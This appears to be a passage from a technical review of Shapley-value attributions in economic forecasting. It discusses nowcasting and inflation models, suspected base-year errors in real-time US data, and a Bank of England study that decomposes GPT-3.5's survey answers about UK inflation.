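Chapman and Desai computed their attributions on a model trained on the whole sample, including April 2020, so nobody could have had that model in that month. If "all predictors" includes the deposit stream, the stream's negative contribution probably reflects hindsight. The contribution of large bank transfers may also reflect hindsight. These transfers rank among the five most important features, and they surged at the start of the pandemic after falling in 2008.

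Readers cannot check this from the published results, because Chapman and Desai plot the curves for paper items and total payments but not for deposits, and they don't discuss the deposit stream's contribution in April. An easy check would be to draw the deposit curve and see whether it turns down at high growth rates, then retrain the model on data up to March 2020 and compare. One complication is that total retail payments, which include the deposits, are also a feature. The benefit payments therefore enter the model twice, and their effect is spread over two inputs whose contributions an economist would have to add together.

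The authors warn that Shapley values do not provide "causal inference". They are also concerned that several payment streams are correlated, because KernelSHAP is sensitive to correlation. They say TreeSHAP reduces the problem to some extent. With trees of depth one, the problem arises earlier, during training, when the procedure picks among similar streams more or less arbitrarily, as the lasso did with correlated genes.

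### Neural networks with named inputs

None of this requires a tree-based model. In Chapman and Desai's tests, a neural network with a hidden layer of three units nearly matched boosting for GDP in the middle row of the table, with 82 percent of the factor model's error against 81 percent for boosting. The network clearly beat boosting for wholesale sales. KernelSHAP could have explained this network too.

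*Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025), a doctoral thesis, nowcasts GDP in Singapore, a small open economy where foreign shocks arrive quickly. The data run from 1990 to mid-2023 and cover about 70 variables, including prices, production, trade, investment, population and employment. The thesis compares penalized regressions, tree ensembles, two neural networks, and methods that compress the data into a few components. One network, a gated recurrent unit, carries information forward from one quarter to the next. The penalized regressions, compression methods and neural networks typically had errors 40 to 60 percent below those of a random walk, an autoregression and a dynamic factor model.

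For the two networks, Attolico used integrated gradients instead of SHAP. As in the Canadian study, this gives a number for each named indicator. Attolico ranked the top ten indicators separately for the periods before, during and after the pandemic, and tracked the importance of industrial production in the recurrent network quarter by quarter from 2017 to 2023.

The thesis also gives a margin of error for the attributions, which Chapman and Desai do not. Attolico used a block bootstrap, which resamples the history in runs of consecutive quarters to preserve the order within each run, and recomputed the importance of every indicator on each resample. This is a sensible precaution with at most 134 quarters and 70 variables. If an interval is wide, the ranking could easily have come out differently. Narrow intervals show that the ranking is stable, but not that it is faithful, because a biased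 method can give the same wrong answer on every sample.

The networks are harder to interpret than a regression, but they use the same official statistics. If a network gave industrial production a large weight in 2020, an economist could compare that with what Singapore's factories were doing at the time, because industrial production has a meaning and a recorded history outside any model.

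## Forecasts of US unemployment and inflation: how their attributions were checked

The studies in this section forecast unemployment or inflation months ahead instead of nowcasting them. The models and Shapley calculations are much the same as in nowcasting, but forecasters have checked their attributions more carefully. The most thorough study is *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, by the Bank of England economists Buckmann and Joseph (2022). It compares attributions across several types of model, checks whether the learned relationships make economic sense, and tests the attributions against what happened to unemployment. Most of these checks show whether a model has learned something true about the economy rather than whether the Shapley values describe the model correctly.

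### Predicting unemployment a year ahead

Buckmann and Joseph predicted the change in the US unemployment rate over the coming year. They took monthly data for 1959 to 2019 from FRED-MD, a public database of US indicators, and picked nine series by hand: industrial production, consumption, personal income, the S&P 500, business loans, the three-month Treasury bill rate, consumer prices, the oil price and the money supply. The tenth predictor was the latest known annual change in unemployment.

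They made 359 forecasts, for January 1990 to November 2019. Every 12 months they retrained the models on all the data up to that point. They left a gap between the training data and the first forecast so that no model was trained on outcomes that were still in the future when the forecast was made. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the forecast error in percentage points.

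| Model | Whole period | 1990s | 2000 to Aug 2008 | Sept 2008 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.718 |
| Support vector regression | 0.565 | 0.470 | 0.489 | 0.709 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.762 |
| Past unemployment only | 0.608 | 0.472 | 0.503 | 0.811 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.481 | 0.886 |

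A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Support vector regression fits a smooth curve and ignores small errors. Ridge regression is a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Gradient boosting beat ridge regression by 0.17 points after September 2008 but by less than 0.04 points in each of the earlier periods. The evidence that boosting learned something the linear model missed therefore comes mainly from one crisis and the recovery that followed.

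Buckmann and Joseph computed the attributions using KernelSHAP with an interventional baseline. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, and 50 of them were enough to give accurate values for the boosted model. TreeSHAP gave very similar results in under two seconds, so the software computed the chosen quantity accurately. Switching to TreeSHAP's path-dependent version did not change the results markedly.

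### Agreement between models

Buckmann and Joseph measured a feature's importance by its Shapley share, which is its average fraction of the total absolute Shapley values. The models ranked the features in a broadly similar order, with industrial production, the S&P 500 and consumption at the top. Ridge regression differed most from the rest. They also plotted each feature's Shapley value against its level, and the curves were very similar in all four machine-learning models. They took this as a sign that the learned relationships were "meaningful and robust".

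The four models learn in very different ways, so a pattern that appears in all of them probably comes from the data rather than a quirk of one algorithm. But they all learned from the same history and would all pick up any coincidence in it. Buckmann and Joseph also explained all four with the same method, so a flaw in it could affect every explanation in the same way.

Disagreement between attributions is hard to interpret too. When the researchers trained the models on all 97 series that had no gaps, the random forest, the support vector regression and the neural network forecast about equally well, with errors between 0.55 and 0.57. The Shapley shares of the support vector regression and the neural network had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but of only about 0.7 with those of the forest, and the curves no longer matched. Each attribution may still have described its own model correctly,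 because models can use 97 overlapping series in many different ways and forecast equally well.

Buckmann and Joseph trained the boosted model ten times, changing only the random seed. The overall shares barely changed, but the Shapley values for a single month sometimes differed substantially. Explanations of single forecasts are therefore less stable than accounts of what the model generally relies on. Averaging the ten models helps, as long as people also use the averaged model to forecast.

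### Curves that make economic sense

Some of the curves match what an economist would expect. In the machine-learning models, a large fall in the S&P 500 predicted a large rise in unemployment a year later, while a large gain predicted only a small decrease. Ridge regression cannot capture this asymmetry because it can only fit a straight line between share prices and unemployment.

In the curve for past unemployment, a very large rise over the past year made a further rise less likely than a moderate one did. Buckmann and Joseph found that recession months accounted for much of this downward slope. They then gave the boosted model a recession indicator and isolated the indicator's interaction with past unemployment. During recessions, large past increases lowered the forecast further. Adding the indicator reduced the forecast error only from 0.559 to 0.554, which suggests that the model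 could already separate recessions from normal times using the other series.

Buckmann and Joseph did investigate the curves, but a plausible curve is weak evidence because economists can often explain several shapes. After the 2008 crisis, the ridge model learned that rising unemployment predicts a further rise. An economist could easily have accepted that as ordinary persistence, but Buckmann and Joseph put it down to a single episode, in which unemployment was at least one percentage point higher than a year earlier for 23 months in a row.

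Comparing a model's curve with earlier research cannot count against the model if a familiar curve is treated as support and an unexpected one as a discovery. In *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, Agyekum (2026) applied SHAP to a boosted model of Canadian inflation. The Phillips curve is the tendency for inflation to be lower when unemployment is high, and earlier US research found that it steepens, if at all, when unemployment is low. Agyekum's curve steepened only above about 10 percent unemployment, a level associated with the 2020 pandemic shock. Agyekum presents this as a finding, and it may be one, but it rests on a few very unusual months.

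In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo instead build theory into the model as constraints. This can make the results easier to use, but a curve that has to follow the theory can't be evidence for it.

The curves and the forecasts also come from different models. Buckmann and Joseph drew the curves from models trained on samples from the whole period. With boosting, the error of these models was 0.431, compared with 0.559 in the forecasting test. The curves show what a model could learn with hindsight, which may not be what a forecaster's model had learned by 2005.

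### Regressing the outcome on the Shapley values

A large Shapley share means that the model relied on a feature, but not that it was right to. Joseph, who later decomposed a language model's inflation estimates as well, proposed a test for this in *From interpretability to inference* (2019). The test, called a Shapley regression, fits the actual outcomes to the Shapley values:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

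Here $y_t$ is the actual change in unemployment and $\phi_k(x_t)$ is the Shapley value of feature $k$ for that month's forecast. If industrial production raised a forecast by 0.4 points, a coefficient of one means the outcome was also 0.4 points higher on average, holding the other contributions fixed. A coefficient above one means the model underestimated the feature's effect, and a coefficient between zero and one means the model overestimated it. A negative coefficient means the feature tended to push the forecast in the wrong direction.

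The Shapley value already has a sign, so a useful feature should have a positive coefficient even if, like industrial production, it usually rises when unemployment falls. The test is therefore one-sided, and a low p-value is evidence that the coefficient is above zero. Buckmann and Joseph obtained these results for the boosted model:

| Feature | Coefficient | p-value | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
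| Industrial production | 1.132 | 0.000 | 0.217 |
| S&P 500 | 0.942 | 0.000 | 0.191 |
| Consumption | 1.103 | 0.000 | 0.177 |
| Past unemployment | 1.443 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Business loans | 3.086 | 0.000 | 0.066 |
| Treasury bill rate | 4.273 | 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Personal income | −0.394 | 0.682 | 0.040 |
| Oil price | 0.298 | 0.387 | 0.035 |
| Consumer prices | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.021 |
| Money supply | −8.468 | 1.000 | 0.016 |

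The four features the model relied on most all have coefficients fairly close to one. The model made too little use of business loans and the Treasury bill rate. Because the test is one-sided, the p-value of 1.000 for the money supply means that its contributions, though small, were consistently in the wrong direction, not that the evidence is weak. Buckmann and Joseph suggest removing variables with negative coefficients.

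The p-values need some caution. Each outcome is a change over 12 months, so the outcomes for neighbouring months overlap by 11 months. The 359 forecasts therefore contain much less evidence than 359 independent forecasts would.

A Shapley regression tests whether the contributions are associated with the outcomes, but not whether they are assigned to the right features, because the features themselves are not in the regression. If a programming error swapped the labels of industrial production and the money supply, industrial production's coefficient of 1.132 would appear next to the money supply.

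The same problem arises without a programming error. Consider again the model that uses only the first of two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The conditional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.45\,x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.45\,x_2.$$

The attributions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ add up to the prediction, $x_1$. If the outcome is $x_1$ plus unrelated noise, it also equals $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ plus noise, so with enough data the Shapley regression gives both inputs a coefficient of one. The second input therefore passes the test even though the model doesn't use it. Many other ways of dividing a good prediction would pass too, because the regression only has to rebuild the prediction from its parts.

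The test doesn't identify causes either. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025) applied it to a random forest and concluded that expected inflation, past inflation, rainfall and the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output) were the main drivers of Indian inflation. The paper's regression supports the narrower claim that these variables' contributions to the forest's predictions moved with inflation. That could happen even if expected inflation had no effect of its own and only reflected the same news as actual inflation.

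### Moving a forecast and improving it

Buckmann and Joseph also computed an older measure, permutation importance. They shuffled one feature's values across the test months and measured how much the forecast error grew. This ranking differed from the Shapley ranking. In the random forest, for example, the Treasury bill rate looked more important by permutation than by Shapley value.

Permutation importance measures a feature's contribution to accuracy, while these Shapley values measure its contribution to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts $a + b$, but the outcome is $a$, and the two inputs are unrelated. Then $b$ affects the forecasts and gets sizeable Shapley values. Its permutation importance is zero, because the model's error is always $b$, and shuffling $b$ reorders the errors without changing their average size.

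Buckmann and Joseph checked this explanation by shuffling the features again and measuring how much the prediction changed instead of how much the error grew. The resulting ranking was much closer to the Shapley ranking. They also applied the error-based measure to the models trained on samples of the whole period, and again the rankings agreed. The discrepancy therefore came mainly from relationships that changed between the training years and the test years.

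Permutation importance can understate the importance of two features that contain the same information, because shuffling one leaves the other intact. It also requires the outcome, so it can't be calculated for a forecast of a month that hasn't happened yet.

The Shapley formula can divide a model's accuracy among its features instead of its prediction. In *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2024) introduce a "performance-based Shapley value", which splits a model's forecast error among its features. In the example above, with squared error, $a$ reduces the error by its variance and $b$ increases it by its variance, so $b$ gets a negative value. An earlier version, *Anatomy of Out of Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (2022), includes a score for how well the two kinds of ranking agree. The researchers found important discrepancies between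 them for US inflation.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, divided up accuracy among groups of features. They trained boosted trees on statistics about the individual shop prices behind the UK consumer price index. They then added this forecast to a combination of two others, one based on macroeconomic series and one on past inflation alone. The value of a coalition was the percentage by which the addition reduced the mean absolute error when the boosted trees used only those groups. Averaged over horizons of one to 24 months, the contributions were:

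| Group of features | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices that did not change | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Middle of the distribution of price changes | −0.78 | 0.68 |
| Largest price changes (top three deciles) | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| Smallest price changes (bottom three deciles) | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Month of the year | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Total | −0.40 | 2.91 |

The −0.78 means that these statistics made the inflation forecast less accurate, by an amount equal to 0.78 percent of the error. The table does not show whether they raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much, and they may have moved it a great deal in both periods.

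Chen, Gao and colleagues retrained the boosted trees for each of the 32 coalitions, so they did not have to choose a baseline to replace the missing groups. However, their results describe 32 models instead of one. Buckmann and Joseph did not retrain for their Shapley values because a model trained without a feature is not the model they wanted to explain.

By contrast, *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) uses grouped Shapley values to divide an estimate. Its neural network estimates US trend inflation, which nobody observes directly, so there is no forecast error to divide. The paper splits the monthly signals that make up the trend among nine groups of indicators, setting any missing group to its median.

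The appropriate version depends on the user. Someone deciding which data to pay for should look at contributions to accuracy, while someone asking why a model produced a particular output needs contributions to the prediction, including those from features that made the output worse.

### Revised data and real-time data

The unemployment results above use revised data, which forecasters did not have at the time. Buckmann and Joseph repeated the exercise with archived data vintages for forecasts from August 2000 to November 2019. The boosted model's error was 0.63 on real-time data and 0.62 on revised data, so they did not investigate further. But they reported only how the forecast errors compared, and a model's attributions can change even if its error stays the same.

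Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, compared both. They forecast US inflation, as measured by the consumer price index (CPI), from nine features. One of these was inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. They built one dataset from the figures available at the time and another from today's revised figures, and trained the same models on each. For a random forest forecasting three months ahead, they retrained the model for each forecast and computed SHAP values for that forecast alone. These are the mean absolute values for the main features, in percentage points:

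| Feature | Revised data | Real-time data |
|---|---|---|
| PCE inflation | 0.778 | 0.039 |
| Current CPI inflation | 0.223 | 0.834 |
| Payroll growth | 0.214 | 0.332 |
| GDP growth | 0.117 | 0.059 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.072 | 0.107 |

PCE inflation ranked first of the nine features on revised data and sixth on real-time data. The root-mean-square error was 0.896 on revised data and 0.917 on real-time data, a difference well within what chance would produce. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the forest's reliance on PCE inflation was largely a "hindsight artifact". They suggest that the first published figures are too unreliable to be useful, so a model trained on them learns to rely on the CPI instead.

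The fall from 0.778 to 0.039 overstates the change. The CPI and the PCE index measure nearly the same thing, and as the value for one fell, the value for the other rose. Their combined value fell from 1.00 on revised data to 0.87 on real-time data. When two features are so similar, a small difference in the data can make a forest switch from one to the other.

The forest also forecast poorly at this horizon. Assuming that inflation would stay where it was gave an error of about 0.81 on either dataset. The SHAP values may describe the forest accurately, but readers can learn little from them about what helps to predict inflation.

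### Hindsight or a fault in the data

The case for hindsight depends on PCE inflation being heavily revised. Agyekum and Obese report the following revisions to annual growth rates, measured in percentage points as the final figure minus the first:

| Series | Mean revision | Standard deviation | Largest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.354 |
| Payrolls | −0.034 | 0.401 | 1.025 |
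| PCE price index | 1.436 | 3.181 | 11.148 |
| Real GDP | −1.762 | 4.513 | 15.130 |

The figures for PCE inflation are not believable. A revision of 11 points would mean, for example, that the BEA first announced that prices had fallen by 9 percent over a year in which they had risen by 2 percent, and it made no such announcement.

A change of base year could produce these numbers. A price index is set to 100 in its base year, and when the BEA moves the base to a later year, every value in the index falls by the same proportion. This doesn't affect inflation if both index values come from the same vintage. Suppose the index stood at 120 a year ago and prices have since risen by 2 percent. On the old base the new value would be 122.4. If the BEA has meanwhile divided the whole series by 1.1, it publishes 111.3 instead. Comparing that with the old 120 gives inflation of −7.3 percent, an apparent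 revision of 9.3 percentage points. The error lasts for 12 months, until both values are on the new base.

The signs in the table fit this explanation. The BEA measures real GDP in the dollars of a base year, and moving to a later base year, when prices were higher, makes the amounts larger. The same mistake would therefore make the first growth figures too high and the revisions negative, as they are on average for GDP. It would make the revisions to PCE inflation positive, which they are. Revisions are small for payrolls, which count jobs and have no base year, and for the US CPI, which has kept the same base year throughout.

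The sizes of the revisions also fit changes of base year. If a fraction $p$ of months had an apparent revision of $d$ points and the others had none, the mean revision would be $pd$ and the standard deviation $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The PCE figures then give $p \approx 0.17$ and $d \approx 8.5$. Over 26 years, 17 percent of the months is about 53, or 12 months for each of four or five changes of base year, which is reasonable for an index that gets a new base every few years.

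It is less certain that the fault reached the forecasting models. Agyekum and Obese say they use annual growth rates to avoid breaks when the base year changes, but that works only if both index values come from the same vintage. Their formula for the real-time features takes the data as they stood on the day that month's CPI came out. If they applied it to both values, the inflation rates are sound and the fault affects only the table of revisions. However, they also describe the real-time data as using the first-release date "of each observation", which could pair a value on the new base with one on the old.

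The forecast errors are some evidence that the fault reached the models. At the 12-month horizon, an ordinary linear regression on all nine features had an error of 2.17 on real-time data and 1.78 on revised data. The errors of models that used neither PCE inflation nor GDP barely differed between the two datasets. A linear regression applies the same coefficient to sound and faulty values, so a few months of badly wrong inflation rates could make its forecasts much worse. But real noise in the first releases would have a similar effect, and the difference was not statistically significant.

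Agyekum and Obese discuss several limitations, including the modest sample, the lack of tuning and the use of SHAP values for only one model at one horizon. They do not mention changes of base year. Buckmann and Joseph had noticed that the archive re-indexed some series between vintages. They took each set of features and outcomes from a single vintage and computed changes within it, so the different levels did not distort those changes.

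Even with sound data, the revised dataset would include some information that was not available when the forecast was made. The PCE index comes out about two weeks after the CPI, so on the day of the forecast the latest PCE figure is a month older than the latest CPI figure. This could lead a forest to rely more on the CPI. But a month's delay in an annual inflation rate is a small disadvantage compared with the revisions in the table.

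A data fault is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the swing, so the result is not yet good evidence of hindsight. Someone with the code could settle the question by recalculating real-time PCE inflation with both index values from the same vintage. If the fault is real, the impossible values will appear in runs of 12 months after each change of base year. If PCE inflation remains unimportant once those values are corrected, the hindsight explanation becomes much stronger.

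The SHAP values could be correct in either case. A forest trained on a faulty series would gain little from using it, and 0.039 would then accurately measure how little it used the series. The explanation for that number would be wrong. The SHAP comparison would also have revealed a fault that was not apparent from the forest's error, which barely changed.

### Which checks concern the target and which concern the model

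The checks in these studies compare attributions with different things, and that determines what they can establish.

| Check | What it compares | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between model types | Attributions from different models | The target: whether a pattern is in the data |
| Plausible curves | Attributions and economic theory | The target: whether the model learned something sensible |
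| Shapley regression | Attributions and outcomes | The target: whether the contributions matched events |
| Error-based importance | Forecast errors with and without a feature's information | The target: whether the feature helped |
| Real-time and revised data | Attributions from models trained on different vintages | The data: whether the model's reliance on a feature depends on the vintage |
| KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP | Two calculations of the same quantity | The model: whether the calculation is accurate |
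| Shuffling a feature and recording the change in the prediction | Attributions and the model's response | The model: whether the attributions are faithful |

Only the last check compares the attributions with an intervention on the model. Buckmann and Joseph used it to explain why two rankings differed, not to test Shapley values, and it is a rough test. It gives one average per feature, so it can't confirm the explanation of a single forecast. It also shuffles each feature independently of the others, which favours the interventional version of the Shapley value over the conditional one. But it requires only the ability to rerun the model with different inputs, without outcomes or economic theory.

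## Bank of England researchers decompose a language model's inflation estimates

The forecasters' method of changing a model's inputs and recording how its output changes also works on a language model if its inputs can be identified. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, chose a case simple enough to use the method almost unchanged. The three Bank of England researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the Bank's household survey on inflation. Each prompt contained three pieces of information about prices, and the researchers calculated how much each piece contributed to the answers. A revised version, *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026), came out in June 2026 with the same decomposition and some further tests.

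### Survey answers from simulated households

In the quarterly Inflation Attitudes Survey, people across the UK say how much they think prices have changed over the past 12 months. Anesti and colleagues turned each respondent into a persona, for example a man aged 16–24 who lives in the Midlands, rents his home and earns more than £45,000. The prompt described the persona and gave recent inflation rates of 17 percent for food (9.8 percent in restaurants and cafes), about 88 percent for energy and about 5 percent for other goods. It ended with the survey's answer options, shuffled for each persona, and an instruction to choose one without explanation. The researchers converted the chosen range to its midpoint and counted the top option, "risen by more than 15%", as 15.5.

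The inflation rates are averages for the three months before the February 2023 survey. That survey had 4,472 participants, and the study's regressions on demographic groups use 3,808 of them. GPT's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation, so the model had to rely on the prompt rather than on memorized information about the surge.

Anesti and colleagues tested the training cut-off by asking GPT about inflation in February 2023, and got the reply that it had no access to the figure. This is weak evidence, because GPT gave much the same reply about food prices in February 2021, which fall within its training period. The survey answers are more convincing. When the prompt left out all price information, GPT's average answer was 3.2 percent, while actual inflation was 9.2 percent. With that information, the average rose to 10.8 percent, compared with 8.6 percent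 among the real respondents.

### Eight prompts per persona

Each piece of price information works like a switch. When it is on, the prompt gives the rate for early 2023, and when it is off, the prompt gives a rate of zero. Food and restaurants share one switch, energy has another and other goods have the third. Three switches have only eight settings, so the researchers could run every coalition. Writing $F$, $E$ and $O$ for food, energy and other goods, the Shapley value of energy is

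$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[v(E)-v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[v(FE)-v(F)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[v(EO)-v(O)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[v(FEO)-v(FO)\bigr].$$

Each $v$ is the average of answers that GPT actually gave. Unlike KernelSHAP, this calculation doesn't have to sample coalitions or fill in missing features from background data. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging them across personas gives the Shapley value of the average answer. The whole exercise takes roughly 30,000 short prompts. Longer texts have too many parts for this approach and need other methods.

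The Shapley values were 6.18 points for food and restaurants, 2.79 for energy and 1.76 for other goods, which add up to 10.73. At the baseline, with all three rates at zero, the average answer was 0.07. By the efficiency property, the average answer to the full prompt should be 10.80, close to the 10.76 in the paper's summary statistics. However, the table of Shapley values gives their sum as 11.73 and the average answer as 11.80. Both are about a point too high, probably because of an arithmetic error. The 0.07 difference between them is the average answer at the baseline, which Shapley values always leave out, but Anesti and colleagues interpret it as a minor inconsistency in GPT.

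### Comparing GPT with the shopping basket

Statisticians calculate consumer price inflation from a basket of goods and services. Each item's weight reflects how much households spend on it, so a 10 percent rise in the price of petrol raises inflation much more than the same rise in the price of tea (Office for National Statistics, 2022). Multiplying a group's weight by its inflation rate gives its approximate contribution to overall inflation. Food and restaurants together contribute 0.096 × 17 + 0.074 × 9.8, or about 2.4 percentage points.

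| Price information | Basket weight | GPT's slope | Weight × inflation rate | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 0.17 | 0.68 | 2.4 | 6.18 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.15 | 3.6 | 2.79 |
| Other goods | 0.79 | 0.77 | 3.9 | 1.76 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.60 | 9.9 | 10.73 |

To find the slopes, Anesti and colleagues varied one inflation rate at a time and measured how fast GPT's answer rose where the response was roughly linear. For an accurate estimate, the slopes would equal the basket weights and add up to one, since inflation rises by one point if every price rises one point faster. GPT's slopes add up to 1.60. Its response was four times too strong for food and about three and a half times too strong for energy. The slope for other goods was about right when their inflation was above 2 percent, but between zero and 2 percent GPT's answer hardly changed. Other goods make up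 most of the basket and their inflation averaged 1.7 percent before the surge, so in an ordinary year they would have little effect on GPT's answer.

Energy's Shapley value is below 3.6 even though its slope is too steep, because the slope applies only to modest inflation rates. At 0.15 per point, energy inflation of 88 percent would add 13 points to the answer, but raising energy inflation alone from zero to 88 percent added only 1.74. GPT's response levels off well before 88 percent. The survey's scale may contribute to this, since it limits every persona's answer to at most 15.5.

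The products of weights and rates are only approximate. They add up to 9.9 points, but official inflation was 9.2 percent. According to the Office for National Statistics (2023), housing and household services contributed 3.68 points, of which owner occupiers' costs, rents and council tax made up 1.09. That leaves at most 2.6 points for household energy, one point less than the product in the table.

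The weights probably account for the difference. Anesti and colleagues label theirs as weights for 2022, but their food weight of 0.096 is the one the Office for National Statistics (2023) adopted for 2023, up from 0.093 in 2022. The combined weight of electricity and gas rose by 0.012 from 2022 to 2023, so energy's weight in 2022 was nearer 0.029 than 0.041. Most of the year's price rises happened under the 2022 weights, and 0.029 × 88 is 2.6 points, in line with the official figure.

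With this correction, GPT's 2.79 for energy is close to energy's actual contribution. Its 6.18 for food is still far too high. Food's official contribution was 1.68 points, and adding all 1.11 points from restaurants and hotels gives less than half of GPT's figure.

### Why the gap is a finding about GPT

The basket weights are ground truth for inflation but not for how GPT estimates it, so the gap between 6.18 and 2.4 measures how strongly GPT overreacts to food prices, not an error in the attribution. A simpler experiment without Shapley values confirms the overreaction. With the other rates at their long-run averages, raising food and restaurant inflation from zero to their 2023 rates increased GPT's average answer by 7.04 points.

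The average answer would not have revealed the problem. It was only 1.6 points above official inflation because the model responded too strongly to food and too weakly to other goods, and these errors offset each other.

The attribution is trustworthy because the researchers ran every coalition. Each bracketed term in the formula is the observed difference between the model's answers to two prompts that differ in one respect, and anyone with access to the same model can rerun the prompts.

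Researchers must still make some choices, including how to group the inputs. Anesti and colleagues cite the linearity of the Shapley formula to justify treating food and restaurants as one input, but merging two inputs can change the credit given to a third. Suppose an effect of 3 points appeared only when the food, restaurant and energy rates were all high. The exact Shapley value for energy would be 1 point if the three inputs were separate, but 1.5 if food and restaurants were merged.

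Exact Shapley values also can't show why GPT reacts so strongly to food. In the published prompt, food comes first and other goods come last. The researchers describe shuffling the answer options but not the price information. If GPT gives most weight to whichever inflation rate comes first, the 6.18 would still be correct for these prompts, but it would be wrong to conclude that GPT is especially sensitive to food. Running the same prompts with the rates in a different order would show whether the order explains the result.

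### What households pay attention to

The overreaction to food may be desirable, because GPT was supposed to answer like a household. Bonciani, Masolo and Sarpietro (2024) found in *How food prices shape inflation expectations and the monetary policy response* that food prices have a strong and persistent effect on UK consumers' inflation expectations. Anesti and colleagues compared GPT with real households by regressing the survey's average answer on the same three inflation rates. The coefficient on food was between 0.30 and 0.32, depending on the period, which is nearly twice food's weight in the basket but less than half of GPT's slope.

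The other coefficients were too unstable to be a useful benchmark. The energy coefficient was 0.05 on data from 2011 to 2021 and −0.02 on data from 2002 to 2021. With energy inflation at 88 percent, energy's contribution would be 4.4 points using the first coefficient and −1.8 points using the second. The researchers had to infer these effects from history because they couldn't ask the same households again in a world where energy prices had not risen. They could ask GPT again under that condition, so its attribution is more reliable than the human one.

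They used regressions for the personal details too. Personas with a mortgage gave answers 1.26 points lower than those in council housing, close to the official difference of 1.54 in the inflation these groups experienced. Among real respondents, the difference was only 0.10. Real respondents aged 55–64 gave answers 5.02 points higher than those aged 16–24, while the matching personas gave answers 0.43 lower. A regression relies on the assumption that such effects add up. The researchers could have measured the effect of age directly by changing only a persona's age.

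Households don't usually know the current rates of food and energy inflation, as Arndt (2024) pointed out in *Expectation formation in Large Language Models*, a discussion of the project at a European Central Bank conference. They also buy different things, so a single food inflation rate doesn't suit every persona. These are good reasons to doubt that the prompts reproduce what respondents knew, but they don't affect whether the Shapley values describe GPT's response to the prompts.

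### Zero, normal or no information

The 2025 version's formula replaces a missing inflation rate with its long-run average, but its results use zero. The 2026 version changes the formula to use zero, and the results stay the same. Using zero means that the Shapley values explain the whole estimate, whereas with long-run averages they would explain why it was higher than in a normal year.

The accounting contributions used to judge GPT's answers also depend on the baseline. Inflation before the surge averaged 2.4 percent for food, 3.8 percent for restaurants, 4.2 percent for energy and 1.7 percent for other goods. Measured from those rates with the paper's weights, the accounting contributions are 1.8 points for food and restaurants, 3.4 for energy and 2.6 for other goods. GPT's small response to other goods would probably look less serious, because their accounting contribution falls from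 3.9 to 2.6 points, while GPT's answer barely changes whether the baseline for other goods is zero or 1.7 percent.

Leaving the price information out of the prompt would give a third baseline. The average answer was then 3.18, compared with 0.07 when the prompt stated that inflation was zero, so stating a rate of zero gives a language model information that omitting the rate does not. With this third baseline, the Shapley attributions would divide only 7.58 points instead of about 10.7.

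The baseline also complicates the study's conclusion about interactions. Energy's contribution rose from 1.74 points when the researchers varied energy alone to 2.79 as a Shapley value. They attribute the increase to food and energy inflation being high together. But when they varied energy alone, they held the other rates at their long-run averages, whereas the Shapley value combines cases in which those rates are zero or at their 2023 levels. This difference may explain some of the increase.

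The interaction between food and energy, with other goods at zero, is $v(FE)-v(F)-v(E)+v(\varnothing)$. The researchers must have these four averages, since the Shapley values depend on them, but the paper doesn't list them. It gives the combined effect of food and energy as 11.09 points. If that is right, adding 5 percent inflation in other goods lowered GPT's answer, since all three together had an effect of only 10.73 points. If the 11.09 is a point too high, like the totals in the table, other goods raised the answer by about 0.6 points. Publishing all eight averages would show whether other goods raised or lowered the answer.

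### Temperature and extreme prices

The Shapley values describe GPT at a temperature of zero, where it almost always picks its most probable answer. Higher temperatures make less probable answers more common. At 1.5, the average answer fell to 9.4 percent and the spread of answers was close to that of the real survey. But some answers were invalid, and some personas reported that prices had fallen, although every rate in the prompt was positive. The personas' answers were also uncorrelated with those of the people they were based on, and even at a temperature of zero the correlation was only 0.03.

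Temperature can affect the attribution. If higher food inflation makes a high answer more probable but not the most probable, GPT's answer at zero temperature doesn't change, and food gets no credit. Attributing the average answer at a higher temperature would capture the shift, but estimating that average for a single persona would take many runs of each prompt.

Arndt asked how random the answers were and whether the researchers had repeated any prompts. The published Shapley values don't include margins of error. With about 4,000 personas and a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the standard error of an average answer is about 0.06, so chance can't explain the result for food. The Shapley values for one persona would be much less certain, partly because the order of the answer options can affect a single answer.

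Energy inflation of 88 percent was also far above anything in recent UK data before GPT's cut-off. GPT's responses to both food and energy inflation became nonlinear below the 2023 rates, and higher food inflation sometimes lowered its estimate. Several of the eight prompts are even more unusual, including one that combines 88 percent energy inflation with no change in any other price. The Shapley values are therefore a poor guide to how GPT would treat an ordinary year.

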